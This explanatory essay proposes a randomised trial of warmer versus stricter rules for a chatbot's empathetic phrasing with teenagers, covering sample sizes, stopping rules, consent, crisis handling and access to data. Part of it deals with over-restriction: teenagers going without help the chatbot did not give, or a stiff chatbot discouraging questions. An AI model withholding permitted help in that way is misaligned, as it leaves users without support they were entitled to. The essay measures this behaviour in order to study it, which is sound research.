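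People can also become less lonely for reasons unrelated to a chatbot's tone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Although 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, the two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. Even a chatbot that uses no friendly phrases could therefore replace some of the conversations a student would have had with classmates, such as asking for help with chemistry homework.

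Some AI may reduce loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial with university students, found that loneliness fell faster among those given a wellbeing app called Flourish. The researchers suspect this was partly because the app encouraged them to do things such as thanking someone in person. A chatbot may help teenagers more by encouraging such actions than by sounding like a friend.

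### What researchers were testing in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published or registered trial appears to have randomly assigned teenagers to different versions of a chatbot's rules and measured how they fare. The closest model is a British trial of limits on social media. *The IRL Trial* (ISRCTN, 2026), its entry in a public trial register, describes a plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford. For six weeks, an app will limit some school year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it overnight. The other year groups will install the same app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety, and the study should finish in May 2027.

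Chen, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Guiding Adolescents' Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, plan to teach 500 students, in only four classes, how to use AI when they are struggling. *Chatbot intervention to help adolescents with digital addictions* describes a planned trial in Hong Kong of a chatbot as a treatment for excessive gaming and social media use. Neither project would show whether OpenAI's chatbot should say "I'm so sorry".

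### A trial of two rules on relational cues

Suppose a company and a university compared two rules for users aged 13 to 17. Both ban romance, claims to be human, and statements such as "only I understand you". Under the stricter rule, the chatbot can acknowledge a user's feelings but can't imply that it has feelings of its own, so it might say "That sounds really painful." Under the warmer rule, it can also say "I'm so sorry" or "I'm glad you told me." Everything else, including advice and crisis help, stays the same.

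The trial would be ethical because experts don't know which rule is better. Participants at the iRAISE Lab left open how much empathy a chatbot should express. Kim and her colleagues showed young adolescents transcripts that differed more sharply than these rules do. A sharper contrast would make an effect easier to detect, but it would also mean giving some teenagers a chatbot that promises "I've got your back no matter what", which many experts already consider risky.

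Teenagers who use the chatbot at least once a week could join if they and a parent agreed. A computer would randomly assign each family to one of the rules, so siblings would be in the same group. Families would know that the study compared two styles of reply but not which one they had.

The researchers would register the primary outcome in advance as loneliness after six months, measured with a standard questionnaire. They would analyze all the teenagers in their assigned groups, including those who stopped using the chatbot. Otherwise, the stricter version could look successful only because lonely teenagers had abandoned it.

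Secondary outcomes would include time spent with friends, dependence on the chatbot, and use of other chatbots. Experts whom Neugnot-Cerioli consulted saw wellbeing partly as a set of abilities, such as tolerating frustration and learning from other people's reactions. Researchers could therefore also ask how each teenager handled a recent disagreement with a friend.

To measure over-restriction, the researchers would ask teenagers every month whether they had wanted help the chatbot did not give, and whether they found it elsewhere. They would also ask whether the teenagers had avoided raising a problem because of how the chatbot talks, since a stiff chatbot can discourage questions without refusing any. Clinicians could separately rate both versions' answers to the same ordinary questions, without knowing which rule produced each answer.

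Questionnaires at six weeks, six months and a year would show whether any effect lasts. By the one-year questionnaire, many of the 17-year-olds would have turned 18 and moved to the adult version, where an increase like the one in fatal crashes might appear.

Keeping people in the study for that long is difficult. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 37% of the 1,182 Character.AI users surveyed completed the second questionnaire, about a year after the first. Kuyken and colleagues kept 87% of their pupils for a year, partly because pupils filled in the questionnaires during a lesson. A chatbot trial could use short questionnaires, pay families for completing them, and ask schools for lesson time.

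### How many teenagers the trial would need

The number depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. With a *d* of 0.1, if you picked one teenager at random from each group, the one with the better rule would be less lonely about 53 times in 100. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570

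The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If a fifth of the teenagers dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,960 per group, or 3,920 in all. If about 10% of teenagers reported going without help, which is the sign of over-restriction, the trial could also estimate the difference between the rules to within about two percentage points.

Researchers could instead assign everyone in a school class to the same version of the chatbot, so that friends in the class could not compare versions. But classmates tend to resemble one another, so each additional pupil from the same class adds less information. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.05, the required number of pupils rises by a factor of 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2, to about 3,450 per group, or 138 classes.

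Assigning families individually is therefore more efficient unless contact between friends weakens the effect by more than about a third. That seems unlikely, because a teenager who sees a friend's chatbot say "I'm so sorry" still uses her own at home.

The effect may be smaller than 0.1. Zhao and colleagues saw a difference of about that size when people gave up AI assistants altogether, and changing a few phrases is a much smaller intervention. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take four times as many participants, or about 6,280 per group. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but OpenAI could fill both groups with about one in 8,000 of the estimated 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week.

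### When to stop, and whom to compare

An independent committee should watch for harm while the trial runs, as one did for MYRIAD. It could follow rules like these, set before the first family joins:

- Review every death, suicide attempt and psychiatric emergency within days, and pause the trial if a reply may have contributed.
- Compare the groups three times during the trial, and stop if one has significantly more serious self-harm at the 1% level.
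- Stop early for benefit only if the evidence is much stronger, at the 0.1% level, because early differences often shrink.

The committee would have to read the conversations and use its judgement, because statistics alone would not protect participants. Suppose 1% of one group and 2% of the other seriously harmed themselves, or about 16 and 31 teenagers in groups of 1,570. The *p* value would be about 0.02, which would not trigger the stopping rule even though the risk had doubled.

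The researchers should also choose a few subgroups in advance. One is teenagers who were lonely at the start, because the stricter rule might help most teenagers slightly but deprive lonely ones of comfort. The researchers should also group participants by age, since the American Psychological Association wants more protection for younger users, and by how long they have used chatbots, because giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts.

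These comparisons would be much less precise than the main one. If half the participants were lonely at the start, a trial with 1,570 per group could reliably detect a difference between the rule's effects on lonely and other teenagers only if it was at least about 0.2. A smaller difference would justify another trial, but not a separate rule for lonely users.

### Consent, crises and changing models

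In MYRIAD, parents could opt their children out, and the researchers then asked the pupils whether they agreed to take part. A study of private conversations should require active agreement from pupils and their parents. That would exclude teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents, and they may be the ones who depend on it most. Researchers could reduce the problem by relying on questionnaires and asking separately for permission to see conversations, so that teenagers could take part without letting anyone read what they had typed.

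Researchers should not randomly withhold crisis help, so if a participant mentioned suicide, the chatbot would switch to the same crisis procedure in both groups. The teenager's results would stay in the analysis. Researchers could separately compare two crisis replies if clinicians considered both adequate. One might give a hotline number, while the other gave the number and offered to help write a message to a trusted adult. The researchers would then ask whether the teenager had contacted anyone.

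The company may replace its model during the trial, as OpenAI did while the Youth AI Safety Institute was testing ChatGPT. It could freeze the model for six months, but participants would then miss safety improvements. It would be better to update both groups on the same day and keep only the rule different. The researchers should also run monthly compliance tests, because a new model might make the two versions behave more alike. If the difference between the versions halved and the effect halved with it, the trial would need four times as many teenagers.

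### Access to data, and launches as experiments

Researchers can learn a lot without a company's help. Zhao and colleagues used software that blocked more than 30 AI assistants, and 326 of the 442 people who answered their final survey shared records of their ChatGPT use. But only OpenAI can change ChatGPT's rules. Researchers could build their own chatbot to test rules, but teenagers in the study might also keep using ChatGPT.

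*Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* argues for independent access to conversation data in a form that protects privacy. In the trial described here, the company could assign the versions and supply coded usage records, while the university kept the questionnaires. A contract should guarantee the university's right to publish whatever it finds.

In September 2026, OpenAI opened a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with awards of up to $1 million, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026). The criteria include the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies. One full award would provide about $255 for each of the 3,920 families to cover staff, software and payments to participants. It would not pay for the larger trial needed to detect an effect of 0.05.

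A company can also learn from a launch if it introduces a rule in different places at different times. Masten and colleagues could study licensing laws because they had two decades of data from states with different rules. OpenAI planned to bring ChatGPT for Teens to its last market, Australia, three weeks after its first. That gap is too short to show much change in loneliness, and Australian teenagers were a poor comparison group because Australia had recently introduced age limits for social media. The country's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, was still studying those limits in *Early days, early insights* (2026).

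When OpenAI next revises its rules, it could divide a country into 40 regions, apply the new rule immediately in 20 chosen at random, and apply it in the rest six months later. Anonymous school surveys could then include teenagers who would never have asked a parent to sign a consent form.
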